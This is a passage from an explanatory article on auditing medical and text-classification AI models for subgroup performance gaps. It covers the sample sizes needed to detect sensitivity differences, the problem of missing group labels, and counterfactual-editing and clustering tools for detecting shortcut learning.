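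Sensitivity is even harder to estimate for small subgroups. The researchers found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, but they did not collect race or ethnicity. Even if they had, a subgroup making up 2% of the women would have had only about eight cancers in the software group. If screening had found six of those eight, the true sensitivity for that subgroup could have been anywhere between 35% and 97%.

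The overall result wouldn't reveal a problem either. If sensitivity were 60% in a group with 5% of the cancers and 81.6% in everyone else, overall sensitivity would still be 80.5%.

A larger trial will help. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), England plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. At roughly the Swedish cancer rate, a group making up 2% of the women would have about 100 cancers, which could be enough to detect a very large gap if the researchers record who belongs to the group.

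### How to audit by group and by hospital

A hospital doesn't have to run a trial to look for gaps. It can audit a predictor with its own records, in these steps:

1. Choose a way to establish the right answer that doesn't depend on the predictor or the original reading, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or a later diagnosis.
2. Record each patient's age, sex and self-reported race, together with the site, the machine and the type of image.
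3. Apply the cut-off that doctors use in practice, and calculate sensitivity and specificity for each group, with a range for chance.
4. Compare the groups, then compare them again among patients of similar age and severity.
5. Act on any gap above a limit that the hospital set before it saw the results.

The first step is easy to get wrong because doctors usually do further tests only on patients the predictor flags. If the hospital counts only diagnoses from those tests, the predictor will seem to miss almost nobody. The auditors therefore have to follow up at least a random sample of the patients it cleared.

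### How many ill patients does an audit need?

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so the number of ill patients in each group decides what an audit can detect. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the true sensitivities in two groups, a rough formula for the number of ill patients needed in each is

*n* = 7.85 · [ *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) ] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For sensitivities of 60% and 90%, the calculation is 7.85 · (0.24 + 0.09) / 0.09, or about 29.

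| Sensitivities | Ill patients needed per group | All patients per group, if 5% are ill | Women per group, at MASAI's cancer rate with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 29 | 580 | about 3,700 |
| 85% and 90% | 683 | about 13,700 | about 86,000 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of patients needed when that number is small, and a stricter test would need nearly 40 ill patients per group to detect the larger gap. A single hospital could reach that number for many diseases. In the earlier example, the model found 90% of ill patients in one group and 60% in another, and the smaller group had 40 ill patients, so an audit would probably have found the gap.

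Most hospitals see too few ill patients to detect the smaller gap, between sensitivities of 85% and 90%. With 40 ill patients in each group, the software would find 34 in one and 36 in the other, and a difference of two patients could easily be chance. A hospital that sees 50 ill patients a year from a group would need almost 14 years to reach the required 683, and the developer would have changed the software many times by then. Having far more patients in the other group lowers that number, but the smaller group would still need at least about 300.

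Checking more groups makes false alarms more likely. If an audit makes ten separate comparisons and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Correcting for this raises the number of ill patients needed by about 70%, to nearly 1,200 per group for the smaller gap.

Hospitals could pool their records to get these numbers. But pooling can hide a failure at one hospital, so auditors would need to check the combined figures for small gaps between groups and each hospital's own figures for large failures.

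### When the group labels are missing

Many datasets have no usable group labels, and others may have too few patients in each group. When Cajas and colleagues tested their shortcut-detection toolkit on the Boston X-rays, the sample was so small that they combined Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into one "non-White" group. Even then, five diagnoses each had fewer than 20 patients from that group, too few for reliable estimates. The combined figure might also look fine even if a model did well for Asian patients and badly for Black patients.

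An audit also can't compare groups that nobody has recorded, so it could miss that a pneumothorax predictor relied on chest tubes. If someone recorded which patients already had a tube, a small number of patients without one would make the failure obvious, but thinking to record this is the hard part.

### Changing a suspected signal

An audit shows a gap but not its cause. A developer can test a suspected signal by changing it and running the model again. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates most of this for models that classify text.

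They tested it on pairs of sentences, where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, such as "the second sentence contains the word *never*". It writes each pattern as a short true-or-false test in code, so a computer can check every example for it. The system keeps only patterns that are clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

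In this dataset, for example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times higher than usual when *never* appears. That is a fact about the data, and a model trained on it may or may not use it. The system therefore rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, has another language model check the rewriting, and measures

effect = average of [ *p*(label after the edit) − *p*(label before the edit) ]

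If the probability of "contradiction" drops when *never* is gone, the classifier was using the word or something removed with it.

Two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on the same sentences. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa depended on six and used none of the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. So checking the training data for shortcuts isn't enough, and each finished model needs its own test. On reviews, the system found patterns associated with the labels but none that the model depended on, which suggests that it doesn't report a dependence every time it finds an association.

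When a sentence contains several suspected patterns, the system normally removes them together, so an effect attributed to one pattern may partly come from another. Ravuru and Srivastava also used a stricter edit on a set of online comments, removing one pattern and keeping the rest.

Images are harder to edit cleanly, because a developer can paint over a token on an X-ray but not a signal spread over the whole image. She can instead change the source of the signal, such as the X-ray machine. Comparing the model's outputs on X-rays of the same patient from two machines tests the combined effect of every difference between the machines, including differences nobody could name. The second X-ray requires the patient's consent and adds some radiation, so hospitals could do this only for small numbers of patients.

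### Why an unsuspected signal can escape

An experiment of this kind starts with a person or program guessing which signal or source to change. A developer who tests ten suspected signals and finds no effect has learned nothing about the signals she didn't test.

Automating the guesses helps, but it favours signals that are strong or easy to describe. Ravuru and Srivastava's system drops patterns that are only weakly associated with the label. A predictor could still add up hundreds of such patterns, as the models that detected race from nursing notes seem to have done, and removing any one would barely change the output. The language model also has to describe the pattern in words or code, which is much easier for the word *never* than for the grain of a detector.

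Cajas and colleagues' toolkit involves a similar compromise for images. Several of its detection methods give false alarms, so the researchers looked at how many agree. On artificial data without a shortcut, requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms. But when they added a weak shortcut, which shifted the affected numbers by a fifth of a standard deviation, only five methods detected it, so the seven-method rule would miss it. The toolkit also needs labels for each attribute it checks, so it can't identify one that nobody recorded.

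Other tools look for the groups automatically. Spectral Relevance Analysis makes heat maps for many images and sorts them into clusters, in the hope that images where the model used a shortcut will end up together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that the method had trouble with complex features and with data in which very few cases lacked the shortcut. A signal spread over the whole image would be especially hard to find this way, because the heat maps would have no distinctive spot to sort by.

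Finding the shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model can be fixed. Delzer and Bender compared several methods for correcting a model afterwards and found that most need group labels. Methods that use explanations generally worked best, especially one that adds altered images to the training data. But there were often too few cases without the shortcut to tell which corrected model was best.

Because an unsuspected signal can escape these experiments, a hospital also needs to keep counting outcomes after it starts using a predictor. An agency that had to justify a predictor in advance, as Green proposes, would need several of these kinds of evidence, and they come from different people:

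| Basis for oversight | Failure it can detect | Who must act | Data they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | A rule that uses an irrelevant fact | The developer, with experts who read the rule | Inputs that mean something to people |
| Randomised trial | Worse results for patients overall, whatever the cause | Researchers and the health service | Many patients, assigned at random, and their later diagnoses |
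| Audit by group and site | A gap between recorded groups, hospitals or machines | The hospital, a group of hospitals or a regulator | Outcomes, including for patients the predictor cleared, group labels and enough ill patients in each group |
| Changing the input | Dependence on a suspected signal or source | The developer, or an outside tester who can run the model | Pairs of inputs that differ only in that signal or source |
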